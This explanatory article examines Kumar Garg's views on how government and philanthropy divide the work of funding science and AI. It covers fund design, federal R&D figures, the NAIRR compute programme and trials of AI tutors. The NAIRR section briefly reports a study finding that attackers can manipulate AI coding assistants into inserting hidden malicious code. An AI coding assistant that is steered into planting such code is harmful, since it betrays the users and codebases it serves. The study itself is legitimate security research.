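# Kumar Garg on the roles of government and philanthropy in AI policy

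## Who Kumar Garg is and how he divides the work between government and donors

Kumar Garg is president of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs science and technology programmes for donors to fund. He previously worked for eight years in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and then for about six years in the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He came away from those jobs believing that government can fund science on a far larger scale than any donor, but that its agencies tend to fund an idea only after somebody else has shown that it deserves the money. He therefore thinks donors should spend their smaller sums early. He applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), the subject of several of his organisation's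 programmes.

Garg has written few policy papers. Most of his views on record come from podcasts and public talks between 2022 and 2026, often with audiences who already liked the work. The newsletter behind ChinaTalk's *R&D Renaissance with Kumar Garg* (2024) describes him as a mentor. The host of aiEDU's *Kumar Garg* (2025) runs an AI education nonprofit and introduces him as one of its funders. Garg is rarely asked hard questions in these conversations and quotes figures from memory, so the important figures need checking.

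### From OSTP to Renaissance Philanthropy

Garg moved from Delhi to the United States in middle school. At Yale Law School, he worked on a student-led lawsuit against the state of Connecticut for underfunding its schools. That experience and some computer science he had studied in college got him a position at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 2009. A fellowship funded the position, so hiring him cost the White House little. He told aiEDU that after two months he thought he had made a big mistake. By the sixth month, he had put together the administration's first major science initiative, on mathematics and science education, and President Obama had announced it.

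Colleagues then began to bring him other people's ideas. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Kumar Garg Funds Ideas That Are “Big, if True”* (2026), he describes himself as a "wing person" to the technical experts in the office. They knew the subject, and he worked out what each agency could announce and how to present the idea to the president. Some of this work already relied on private money. Williams (2026), in *The ARPA for Philanthropy*, credits him with developing Educate to Innovate, a campaign for science teaching that drew more than $1 billion in donations and in-kind support.

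Garg's boss at OSTP was Tom Kalil, the deputy director. The two worked together again at Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, where Garg ran partnerships. On 6 May 2024, Kalil announced Renaissance Philanthropy in the organisation's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024), with himself as chief executive and a founding gift from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Garg became president. Statements by Kalil or the organisation do not necessarily reflect Garg's views, despite the two men's long history together.

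### How a philanthropic fund works

The organisation exists because rich people give away little of what they have. Garg told ChinaTalk in 2024 that a study of 2,000 wealthy families found them giving less than 2%. He was probably thinking of a 2018 study by the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, which the launch statement cites. It found that nearly 2,000 American individuals and families worth over $500 million gave an average of 1.2% of their assets. Donors tell Garg either that they are still working and mean to give later, or that they have not come across anything exciting. He thinks these explanations amount to the same thing, since busy people do not come across good proposals. A donor who wants to back science can hire a large expert staff or give money to an old university, and many who want to do neither put off the decision.

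Foundations that do have a staff face another problem, which Garg calls "portfolio regret". He described it on the same podcast a year later, in ChinaTalk's *Can donors save science?* (2025). A foundation spends two and a half years scoping a programme, searches the country for someone to lead it and persuades that person to move. Six months into the grants, the world changes. Nobody wants to cancel a programme the foundation has just announced as its new direction, so the staff keep the name and quietly change the contents. After a few such changes, nobody can tell whether the programme worked.

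Pension funds and university endowments mostly hand their money to specialist firms, and anyone who invests directly has to justify it. In philanthropy, direct giving by in-house experts, modelled on the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, came to be seen as the serious approach, while pooled funds got a bad name. Garg regards the difference as an accident of history, and the philanthropic fund is his attempt to bring the investors' arrangement to philanthropy.

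Each fund begins with a thesis, a written statement of what should change in a field within three to five years. Renaissance Philanthropy recruits an expert in the field to run the fund. Donors then supply the money and, like limited partners in a venture capital fund, leave the leader to choose what to support, but they get no return. The leader may support dozens or even hundreds of researchers, and can also fund policy work or efforts to start a market. Staff costs come out of each fund, at a rate that varies. Donors can meet the researchers and follow the strategy closely, or be out of touch for six months, and the work continues either way. Garg turns away donors who already know which three organisations they want to support, because they need an administrator rather than the judgement he offers.

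The fund ends on a set date. Garg takes this idea from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where, he says, programme managers get a badge on their first day with their last day printed on it. A fixed term lets an institution hire people who are at the forefront of a field and let them go before their knowledge is out of date. It also gives people a result to judge. Garg once asked a donor to name the ten best programme officers in America, and the donor wondered how anyone would know. If a fund has a goal and a deadline, the result, good or bad, becomes part of the record its leader takes to the next job.

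In Issues in Science and Technology, Garg gives the example of geologic hydrogen, which forms naturally underground and which companies consider too speculative to invest in. A fund can pay for mapping the subsurface, drilling the first pilot wells and working out the costs. If the answers are good, industry has a reason to take over. The model also applies outside the natural sciences. Doleac (2026) announced in *What's next* that she is building a fund there to reduce crime and violence.

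In a press release, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) reported a two-year total of $533 million by May 2026. Of this, $268 million was for its own programmes and funds, and $265 million was money it says it "unlocked" for other organisations. It is not known how much of the $265 million would have been given anyway. Garg's stated aim is to enlarge the pool of givers, yet he told ChinaTalk that the core donor for the education work was the Walton Family Foundation, which has funded education for a long time. He counts that as a success because Walton became more ambitious about technology, but this is different from persuading someone to give for the first time. The totals show that the fund model can raise money, but how much of it is new remains unclear.

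### Why donors should go first

Garg's ideas about how to use the fund predate it, and he had worked out most of them while still at Schmidt Futures. In *Kumar Garg* (2022), a talk at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, he gave philanthropy two jobs. One is to map an issue before it becomes an active policy topic, which may require only paying for the right people to meet for a few days. The other is to list what needs doing and pay for the first tests.

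His example of the second was antibiotic resistance. Everyone agrees that it is dangerous, but a new antibiotic is a poor commercial product because patients take it for only two weeks and doctors ought to keep the best ones in reserve. Before a legislature has anything to vote on, someone has to devise and test a way to pay for drugs that will mostly go unused. As a precedent, Garg cited an advance market commitment in which the Gates Foundation and five countries promised to buy a vaccine if somebody produced it. He traces Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid vaccine programme, to that experiment ten years earlier.

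Garg calls small, early spending of this sort catalytic funding. It succeeds when government or industry sees the result and pays for the rest. He told Issues in Science and Technology in 2026 that funders outside government have smaller sums to work with, so they have to design things that come earlier "in hopes that other people can catch and run with it."

Garg's explanation for why an agency with billions to spend might not go first is partly about how grants are structured. He told ChinaTalk about neuroscientists who wanted to build a dataset covering the whole brain of a model organism. The project was too big for an individual research project and too small for a university's capital campaign. It also did not fit the awards that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, makes to individual investigators. He thinks donors have the most room to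 act on projects of this middle size, which last three to five years.

The other part is caution, and his own best story only partly supports it. Garg told aiEDU that in 2011 Dan Wattendorf proposed that DARPA learn to make a vaccine in six to twelve months instead of twelve years, with messenger RNA as one of the methods. When Congress was preparing emergency money for Ebola, OSTP suggested including this work. The other science agencies objected that it was too speculative to help in time, and OSTP staff spent a weekend persuading them. The agencies were right about Ebola, although the technology mattered enormously in 2020. So most of the agencies were late, but the early, risky bet was also federal, and no donor appears in the story. I therefore read "agencies come in late" as a claim about bodies like NIH that fund established laboratories through review panels, and think it is much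 weaker as a claim about government in general.

### The BRAIN Initiative

Garg's most detailed example of donors acting before government is the BRAIN Initiative, a brain research programme that OSTP helped to build while he worked there. It started from the observation that new instruments were beginning to let neuroscientists watch hundreds or thousands of neurons interact, the scale at which they might hope to see how a circuit works. Until then, they could mostly only scan a whole brain or record from single neurons.

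The Kavli Foundation, a private funder of basic science, paid for workshops where leading neuroscientists worked out what the instruments might make possible. OSTP turned the idea into an initiative across several agencies. Its staff brought in other foundations and looked for partners among medical technology firms and among cloud companies that could store the data. NIH drew up a plan covering more than ten years, then committed what Garg calls a "number of billions", though he doesn't say how many.

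*Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, supports the outline of Garg's account. It also describes a meeting and the activities that followed it as the catalyst for the initiative, and describes an alliance of government, philanthropy and nonprofits jointly funding it.

The case is still only one success, picked afterwards, which makes it weak evidence for a general rule. Foundations sponsor many workshops, and Garg doesn't say how many led nowhere. The division between government and donors also leaves out a job that this case required. Before the workshops could lead to an NIH budget, people inside the White House, with the time and standing to do it, had to take the idea from the neuroscientists to the agencies and the president. Garg knows this well, since he did that kind of work for eight years, but it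 means that early money from donors is worth much less when nobody in government is ready to act on the result.

### The size of the gap

That dependence became pressing in 2025, when the Trump administration set out to cut federal research funding. In a June interview, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider asked Garg how his model measured up against a one-third cut at NIH. "There's no world in which philanthropy fills the gap," Garg answered. He said the United States spends on the order of $200 billion a year on research and development across defence and civilian agencies, about ten times what philanthropy spends on research.

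The first figure is accurate if he meant federal spending, as he evidently did. *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* (2026), from NCSES, the government's statistical centre for science, reports federal commitments of $194.2 billion in the 2024 fiscal year and a provisional $194.1 billion in 2025.

Foundations and other nonprofits supplied about 15% of the nearly $115 billion that went to research at US universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). That is roughly $17 billion. Federal commitments that year were $186.1 billion, about eleven times as much, which is consistent with Garg's "order of magnitude". But the Defense Department accounts for nearly half of the federal total, and without it the ratio is closer to six to one.

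His conclusion holds even if the ratio is six to one. The Stanford Social Innovation Review counted $30.5 billion in cuts to science funding in the administration's proposals for 2026, so donors would have had to nearly triple their giving to cover them. Renaissance Philanthropy's programmes raised about $134 million a year over its first two years, less than 0.1% of the federal figure.

The president asked for 37% less for basic and applied research, but in January 2026 Congress passed a budget that Physics Today describes as nearly flat. Foundation leaders had reached the same view as Garg. Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, said that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs", and Cynthia Friend of the Kavli Foundation said that researchers need a proof of principle before federal agencies will fund them. Mark Raizen, a physicist in Texas who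 relies mostly on philanthropic grants, said that foundations move on once a project has proved itself because it is no longer high-risk, whereas a federal agency will renew support for good work.

Garg's organisation sometimes sounds more hopeful. In their letter in Renaissance Philanthropy's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), he and Kalil say that, with public investment declining, philanthropy has a "once-in-a-generation opportunity, and responsibility, to step up." The two statements are compatible if stepping up means trying more new things, but hard to reconcile if it means replacing lost grants.

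Schneider asked Garg why, if the federal budget matters this much, he doesn't spend all day in Washington lobbying for it. Garg agreed that advocacy on science policy has a very high return "no matter how you run the numbers", and said he still talks to policymakers constantly. He built Renaissance Philanthropy because other groups were already lobbying, and he thought almost nobody was recruiting new donors.

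## What he thinks government should do

Garg wants more from government than money for research. He describes it as a funder, purchaser, convener, regulator and international player, and says an official working on any topic should think about how to combine these roles. Most people, he told Issues in Science and Technology, hear the word "policy" and think of a law, then assume that the law will regulate something.

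### Choosing a role

Garg told aiEDU that his job in the White House was to list the things that were not happening and work out what was stopping each one. People tend to picture policymaking instead as thinking hard to find the right answer, which some mechanism then turns into policy. Depending on the obstacle, government may need to bring people together, pay for something, become a customer or change a rule of its own that is in the way. Sometimes an official only has to announce a goal for other people to start treating it as possible.

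Some good ideas stall because one agency has the idea, another would have to carry it out, and the first doesn't want to boss the second around. A White House official can take the idea to the second agency. Garg also told ChinaTalk that outsiders ask whether an idea is good, while someone who has worked in government asks why the agency that exists to fund such ideas hasn't already funded it. He finds the answer to the second question more revealing.

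He also sees the rules of research funding as obstacles that can be changed, since scientists and officials made them within the past 50 years. During the pandemic, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison ran a programme of very quick research grants and asked applicants what they would do if their existing funding came without restrictions. Many said they would change their research a lot. This surprised Garg, because scientists sit on the review panels and run most of the funding agencies. People who want to build a dataset or tool for their whole field are at a particular disadvantage, because the system gives credit for papers.

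Garg explains the roles with examples from clean energy and brain research. The AI versions of the first four are therefore illustrations, not proposals of his:

- **Funder.** The National Science Foundation (NSF) invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, a web page whose title follows a September 2026 executive order on what agencies should call AI. Some of that money could go to open scientific datasets that no company has a reason to build.
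- **Purchaser.** Garg's examples are electric vehicles and green cement. A state might likewise promise to buy an AI tutor for its schools if the tutor raises mathematics scores by an agreed amount.
- **Convener.** A health agency could get hospitals to agree on a common format for the records that researchers need to train a diagnostic model.
- **Regulator.** The same agency could decide what evidence a company must produce before hospitals use the model, or clear up a privacy rule that stops them from sharing records.

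On the government's international role, Garg told ChinaTalk in 2024 that the United States has been home to many "platform technologies", including messenger RNA, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. He asked how far the country should compete with China by relying on its own strengths, such as its appeal to foreign scientists, its deep capital markets and its universities, and how far it should rely on subsidies. His phrasing suggests that he favours relying on those strengths. He also worried that fewer and fewer of the people he meets have working relationships in China, which makes it harder for Americans to know what is happening there.

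Garg's method is a better guide to spreading the benefits of AI than to limiting its dangers, because it works best when the problem is that something good isn't happening. Much of the argument over AI is about things that are already happening and that some people want to slow down or stop, such as the release of models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An official listing missing projects could still notice that nobody independent is testing these models and fund the tests, but the method gives no guidance on what to do if a model fails them. Garg includes regulation in his list of roles, but when he explains how to choose a role, he mentions it as a possible obstacle.

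### The fields that research money misses

Garg's biggest complaint about government funding is that it pays for research on some of society's problems and hardly any on others. "Once you realize this, it's impossible to unsee," he told ChinaTalk. The country invests a lot in defence research, a decent amount in health, and less in energy and space. Criminal justice, education, job training and housing get very little, although learning, work and a place to live matter to everyone.

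He noticed the gap while he was in the White House. Around 2012, he read a paper arguing that agriculture would be a large source of future greenhouse gas emissions, and he asked colleagues what farming research the administration's climate strategy included. The question puzzled them. Alternative proteins, now an obvious answer, sounded completely random at the time. He had met the same puzzlement about transport research, which could have covered how to build better roads or prepare for automated vehicles.

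The Pentagon sometimes ends up funding research that civilian departments have no budget for. Garg says it has been a major funder of research on alternative medicine because it wants returning soldiers to be healthy. It has also funded some of the most interesting experiments in education and job training, while the Departments of Education and Labor have had almost no research money. To fix this, he proposes a rule of thumb that research and development should be the third bullet point of any plan. If nobody can say what the research would be, he takes that as a sign of a large opportunity.

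The Defense Department's large share of federal research money supports the top of his ranking, but it doesn't show that more spending at the bottom would be worthwhile. A dollar of education research could buy less progress than a dollar of medical research, because whether a teaching method works may depend on the teacher, the school and the pupils, while a drug that works in Boston will probably work in Phoenix. Garg's accidental Pentagon experiments are some evidence against this, though he doesn't say what they found.

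The uneven spending matters for AI because companies build first for customers who can pay. Garg gives an example suggested by Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics. AI is improving weather forecasts, and an earlier warning of the monsoon could raise crop yields considerably in India and other countries. Kremer could estimate what the improvement was worth, but no small farmer will finance a better forecast, so somebody has to add up the value to all of them and pay on their behalf.

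Garg told the story to explain what donors can do, but the same reasoning applies to a government department. A labour department with a research budget could test whether an AI adviser helps laid-off workers find jobs, and publish the results. Without that budget, it would have to rely on whatever the seller chose to report. This example is also an illustration, but it follows closely from his argument that if public research money keeps going where it goes now, publicly funded uses of AI will mostly be in defence and medicine.

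In October 2025, Renaissance Philanthropy posted its input on the redesign of the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Education Department.

### Who does the work

All this requires officials with time to do it. Garg told ChinaTalk that senior people at the National Economic Council and the Council of Economic Advisers, the two White House economic bodies, understood that research, immigration and the commercialisation of inventions drive long-term productivity. Yet often a single person covered all three "plus four others", while a substantial staff worked on debates over marginal tax rates. An official with seven subjects can keep up with the news on each, but it is hard to see how they could also call fifty experts to find out what isn't happening.

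Garg advises people who might fill the gap to start with a fellowship, as he did, and to ask an office for only "a desk and a business card and a phone". The science office had agreed to sponsor his application but was surprised when he won the fellowship and turned up. He drew up a long call list and asked everyone on it what the president should do about mathematics and science education. Kalil took him to meetings and discussed each one with him before and after, explaining what the people in the room really wanted.

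He also wants established researchers to spend time at agencies such as DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, to look for the next generation of projects. People who have worked in government, business and nonprofits see gaps that others miss, and he calls them "tri-sector athletes".

This advice is appealing for AI because so many of the people who understand the newest models work at the companies that make them. It also has two drawbacks that Garg doesn't dwell on. He says most people stay in the White House for two years, and a slow start like his own uses up some of that time. Also, whoever pays a fellow's salary may care about the policies the fellow works on, which is awkward if the fellow is drafting AI rules and the money comes from an AI company or a donor who made a fortune from one.

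Some agencies' results depend on more than their staff. Garg told aiEDU that a big part of DARPA's success is that it can find customers for its inventions inside government. The armed services buy equipment, so a DARPA project that works has potential buyers. The lack of a similar customer makes DARPA hard to copy in the neglected fields. In education, teaching materials are bought by thousands of school districts, each with its own budget and habits, rather than by the federal Education Department. The host of the aiEDU podcast said it took almost four years of building relationships in Ohio to win two state grants of half a million dollars each.

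Garg knows of one organisation that got round the problem, a nonprofit called Project Lead The Way that supplies engineering and science courses. It visited him every year at the White House. It was in 500 schools the first time, 1,000 the next year and 1,500 the year after. It sold through the same channels as textbook publishers, charged what the courses cost to deliver, and used donations only to lower the price for districts that couldn't afford them. A bad year for donations therefore meant fewer schools but didn't threaten the organisation. An agency for education research would need a similar route into schools for any AI tools it produced, or most of them would stop at the pilot stage.

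### Public computing for researchers

The US government's most developed attempt to widen access to AI is public compute, which is computing power that it pays for or arranges for researchers outside large companies. Garg has made no known statement on public compute or the main federal programme for it. His organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, has addressed federal AI research as a whole. In April 2025, the government asked the public how it should rewrite the previous administration's plan for AI research and development, which will set out federal work over three to five years. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, contains 333 responses. Renaissance Philanthropy listed its own "Input on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan" on 13 June, but the listing gives only a title and a date, not the organisation's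 recommendations.

The main programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads. Congress called for a task force in a 2020 law, the task force finished its work in 2023, and a pilot began in 2024. Researchers apply for supercomputer time, cloud computing credits, datasets or access to commercial models. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 outside partners contribute, according to NSF. The Energy Department offered time on its Summit supercomputer. Nvidia pledged $30 million, most of it in cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, put in $500,000.

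In Garg's terms, government is acting here mainly as a convener, with companies providing much of what it distributes. The arrangement has supported work that the companies might not have chosen to do. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found that the risk was real. Another project, at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine how large language models process information internally. But academics who use AI companies' credits to study those companies' products depend on the companies to keep offering the credits.

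NSF is now making the pilot permanent. UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* announced on 1 September 2026 that NSF had chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the national portal, coordinate the suppliers and train users. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, puts the award at $35 million and spells out NAIRR as the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing". That name leaves out "artificial intelligence", probably because of the executive order on terminology.

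Donors have a larger part in the next step. In July 2026, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* addressed its recommendations to philanthropy as well as to government, universities and industry. NSF followed with a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will at first support up to ten hubs, one per state or region. If ten hubs share the money equally, each will get about $10 million. The federal money pays for coordinating each hub's institutions, for specialists who help researchers use the computers, and for training teachers and faculty. Universities, states, companies and philanthropies are to contribute the resources for building and running the computers. NSF names Nvidia, Dell and the Secunda Innovation Fund among the organisations that intend to help, but gives no amounts.

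This nearly reverses Garg's division of labour. NSF says it will play a "catalytic role", the part he assigns to donors, while its partners supply the scale. Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, said the partners would reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone.

Some of those partners have a lot of money. On 8 October, the White House announced a computing consortium of 15 south-eastern universities. Gregory (2026), in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*, quotes the University of Kentucky's president as saying that the consortium's members had already invested $1 billion. A gift in November was a much clearer challenge to the idea that donors can only start things. Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropies, gave $334 million to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of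 Illinois for a single research computing system, which NCSA (2026) expects to launch in mid-2027. The gift is more than three times the budget of the whole hubs programme and nearly half of what NSF invests in AI in a year.

One grant hardly changes the national totals, but it shows that a single donor can outspend a federal programme in a particular area. The donor paid to expand an institution that government had already helped to build. The Illinois centre is 40 years old, already runs systems that NSF paid for, and will put the new machine in a building that opened in 2010 for an earlier supercomputer.

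Garg's question about what is blocking progress is still useful for assessing the hubs. $10 million per hub could help a lot if researchers mainly lack expert help and a way to share machines. But if they mainly lack the machines themselves, the hubs will depend on partners whose contributions NSF can encourage but not require. A region without a rich university or a generous donor may then end up with trained staff but few machines.

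## What he thinks philanthropy can do faster or better on AI

Garg bases his case for donors in AI mainly on what he calls a capability overhang. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that AI models were improving rapidly while very few people or projects were applying them to hard problems in society. If he is right, a modest gift can accomplish a lot, because companies have already paid for the expensive part, the model.

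### Who knows both AI and teaching

Education is his main example. Garg found that the number of technical experts who understood both AI and education was "shockingly small", though plenty of people write about AI in schools. The teams he funds asked the big AI companies for advice and learned that those companies had no in-house education teams, so Renaissance Philanthropy had to train its own specialists. One of them, Ralph Abboud, had a doctorate in machine learning but no expertise in education. He took some time to learn the field, and Garg now counts him among the people who contribute most to the teams' work on language models.

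Garg exaggerated a little when he described his organisation's Tools Competition, an annual prize for education software, as the only large one in the world. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Education* calls it "one of the world's largest". The AI companies weren't entirely absent either. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind had run in five British secondary schools by 2025, using a model fine-tuned for teaching. Its partner was Eedi, a mathematics platform that Garg's programme also supports. Pupils did at least as well with messages that the AI drafted and a human checked as with a human tutor alone.

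The shortage of experts was probably real, but it may not last. Abboud's case suggests that a good engineer can learn enough about education to be useful, and a company can hire such people as easily as a nonprofit can. Donors will have a lasting role only if there is work that companies would leave undone even with the right staff.

### Work that nobody will pay for alone

Garg's best example of such work is the monsoon forecast suggested by Michael Kremer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a better forecast costs $10 million to develop and is worth $3 a year to each of 20 million farmers. Together they would gain $60 million a year, but no farmer will spend $10 million to gain $3. A company could charge each farmer a dollar or two, but collecting the money would be expensive, and anyone who refused could get the forecast from a neighbour. So the forecast may never be developed, although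 it would pay for itself within a few months.

Garg described this to ChinaTalk as a demand-side gap. His usual example of a supply-side gap is a missing shared dataset. He asks researchers to describe their dream dataset, then works backwards to what it would take to build it.

Garg's organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, has a project called KaggleLearn that finds or builds missing education datasets and runs competitions to turn them into useful algorithms. It says Google's Gemini team is using data from one series of competitions, on feedback for student writing, to refine a writing assistant. This fits Garg's argument, because a company used the data once it existed, but it also means that donors paid for something Google could easily have afforded.

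Schools are a less clear case than small farmers, since school districts can buy software and many do. The organisation complains that investors prefer products that can grow or make a profit quickly, whether or not pupils learn more. A donor can add a demand for evidence that pupils are learning, so Garg's education programme should be judged by its own measured results.

### Tutoring for under $1,000

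The programme, the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute (LEVI), is older than Renaissance Philanthropy. Schmidt Futures and the Walton Family Foundation developed it, according to the University of Florida (2024), and its mathematics programme began in 2022. The goal is to double, by 2027, the rate at which low-income middle school pupils progress in mathematics. Garg wants to match the results of intensive tutoring for less than $1,000 a pupil, which he thinks is cheap enough to offer to every child.

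Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of intensive tutoring at several thousand dollars a year in many cases. The best one-to-one programmes raise test scores by a third of a standard deviation or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a third of one would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.)

J-PAL's *Learning Engineering Virtual Institute (LEVI) Partnership and Engagement* lists the seven teams: Carnegie Learning, Carnegie Mellon University, Eedi, Khan Academy, Rising Academies, the University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Florida. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, evaluates the programme. In 2025, Garg said that two of the seven were "on track to potentially accomplish this goal". He didn't name them, but Rising Academies and Carnegie Mellon are the most likely candidates, because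 the Learning Agency, which helps to run the programme, highlights their results in *Supporting AI-Based Solutions to Double Math Learning*.

Rising Academies has the more striking result. It runs schools in Ghana and built Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp on a basic phone. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, gave pupils at five of its schools two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, while pupils at six others carried on as usual. Between February and August 2023, the Rori pupils improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test and the others by 2.1. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, for about $5 a pupil.

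On those numbers, Rori more than doubled the rate of learning at a tiny fraction of Garg's price limit. But the trial was small. The researchers assigned whole schools, so they had only 11 units to compare, yet their significance test treated each pupil as independent. A quarter of the pupils missed the final test. The Rori pupils also did an extra hour of mathematics a week, so some of the gain may have come from the practice rather than the AI.

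Carnegie Mellon's team has pupils practise on a commercial program while university students watch over Zoom and step in. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied 635 pupils at one American middle school, who had the software alone in the autumn and human tutors as well in the spring. Growth on a standard test was 61% higher with the tutors. Since every group had tutors in the spring, the comparison can't fully separate their effect from whatever else changed during the year. An earlier year-long study by the same group found that pupils with human tutors got further in the software. They did not do significantly better on state tests overall, although weaker pupils did.

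An increase of 61% is also well short of double, and human tutors cost money. Gurung and colleagues cite another trial in which pupils who alternated between a tutor and a computer gained nearly as much as they would have from full tutoring, at 30% lower cost. If full tutoring costs $3,000, the alternating version still costs $2,100.

The largest trial of an AI tutor in public schools gave a much less encouraging result. Over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial lessons. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, around a fifth of what the best tutoring achieves. Practice on Khan Academy without the AI seems to raise scores about as much. Khan Academy is one of Garg's seven teams, but the trial had other funders and tested the product rather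 than his programme.

The children hardly used the tutor, though the price, about $15 a pupil, was no obstacle. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical pupil asked it nothing in most sessions where they made a mistake. Most of the messages they sent were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Khan Academy's leaders have admitted that the tutor was "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned the site so that the tutor starts by itself.

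Yet AI can teach well when the student wants to learn. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, within a margin of about four percentage points. Together with the Tennessee trial, this is good evidence for Garg's overhang, but it changes what work is missing. Garg stresses the shortage of people who know both AI and education. The Tennessee classrooms already had the tutor but lacked a way to get a reluctant 12-year-old to ask for help. Carnegie Mellon's human tutors may be useful mainly because they get reluctant pupils to engage, since pupils spent 25% more time on their work once the tutors arrived.

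For now, Garg's "on track" claim rests on small studies, but J-PAL describes four large randomised trials by teams in the programme that will provide better evidence. In *It Takes a Village (Plus AI)*, Carnegie Mellon plans to recruit 4,800 to 6,000 pupils. *A Large RCT of ALTER-Math* will cover 7,500 pupils at 50 schools, only some of which will use the University of Florida's system, in which the child teaches an AI character. Eedi's trial, *Bridging the Gap*, will cover about 5,900 pupils in the UK during the 2026–27 school year, and Carnegie Learning plans to run *Personalizing Math Instruction At Scale* in 30 to 35 schools that same year. The results will therefore arrive at about the time the five-year programme is due to end.

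### Early reading

Donors haven't waited for the trials. In September 2025, the Gates Foundation committed $550,000 to coordinating the mathematics programme (Gates Foundation, *Renaissance Philanthropy Fund*, 2025). In March 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy launched a second programme, LEVI Literacy, with $40 million raised towards a $100 million target (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). Romy Drucker of the Walton Family Foundation, an anchor funder of both programmes, said it was "building on the success of LEVI Math".

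The new programme aims to halve the number of struggling young readers in five years. Garg had described the idea to ChinaTalk a year earlier. A child would speak into a device, and software would estimate whether the child's language was developing normally. Specialists can already hear warning signs of problems such as dyslexia, he argues in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Why LEVI Literacy Is Betting On AI To Improve Early Reading*, but there aren't enough of them to listen to every child. Schools therefore tend to wait until a pupil is visibly failing.

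Unlike the tutoring programme, this one would have customers from the start if it produced a cheap and accurate test, because more than 40 American states now require schools to screen all young children for reading problems. Teachers would also ask children to take the test, which would avoid much of the trouble Khanmigo ran into.

But a test only finds the children who need help. If there are too few specialists to assess every pupil, there may also be too few to teach all those the software flags, and a better screener could simply lengthen the waiting list. The programme also plans to offer low-cost teaching tools. Halving the number of struggling readers will depend mostly on those tools, and they will face the same difficulty as the mathematics tutors.

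Garg also hopes to influence companies. He writes in his post that the programme should show that well-aimed gifts can "shape the behavior of the ed tech industry". That would be catalytic funding in his sense, with industry rather than government taking over.

### Mathematics and Lean

Companies have been far more active in mathematics than in schools, so mathematics is a harder test of the claim that they neglect useful work. Tom Kalil has made most of the public statements about the mathematics programme at Garg's organisation. Garg described it to ChinaTalk only as a fund that uses AI to speed up mathematical research.

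The AI for Math Fund started in December 2024 with $9.2 million from XTX Markets, Alex Gerko's trading firm. In Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), Kalil said the ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians like the ones programmers already had. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the fund's advisory board, said the fund doubled its first round because it received so many good applications. In September 2025, it awarded $18 million to 29 projects.

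Many of these projects involve Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians who use it draw on Mathlib, a shared library of results that Lean has already checked. One team is building open-source tools to translate research papers into a form that Lean can verify (EPFL, *Advancing Mathematics with AI*, 2025). Another is connecting Mathlib to a large database of number theory (MIT News, *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*). In March 2026, XTX added $10.5 million for a second round of grants and $3 million for micro-grants and other work to build up the field (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). Everything the grants produce must be open to all.

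Gerko had separately given $10 million in July 2025 to the people who maintain these tools, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Half went to Lean's focused research organisation, a nonprofit team built to produce one tool that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a start-up. The other half went to Mathlib, which had relied on volunteers to review new material and could now hire professional reviewers. Garg worked with Eric Schmidt on creating Convergent Research, the group that supports Lean's team.

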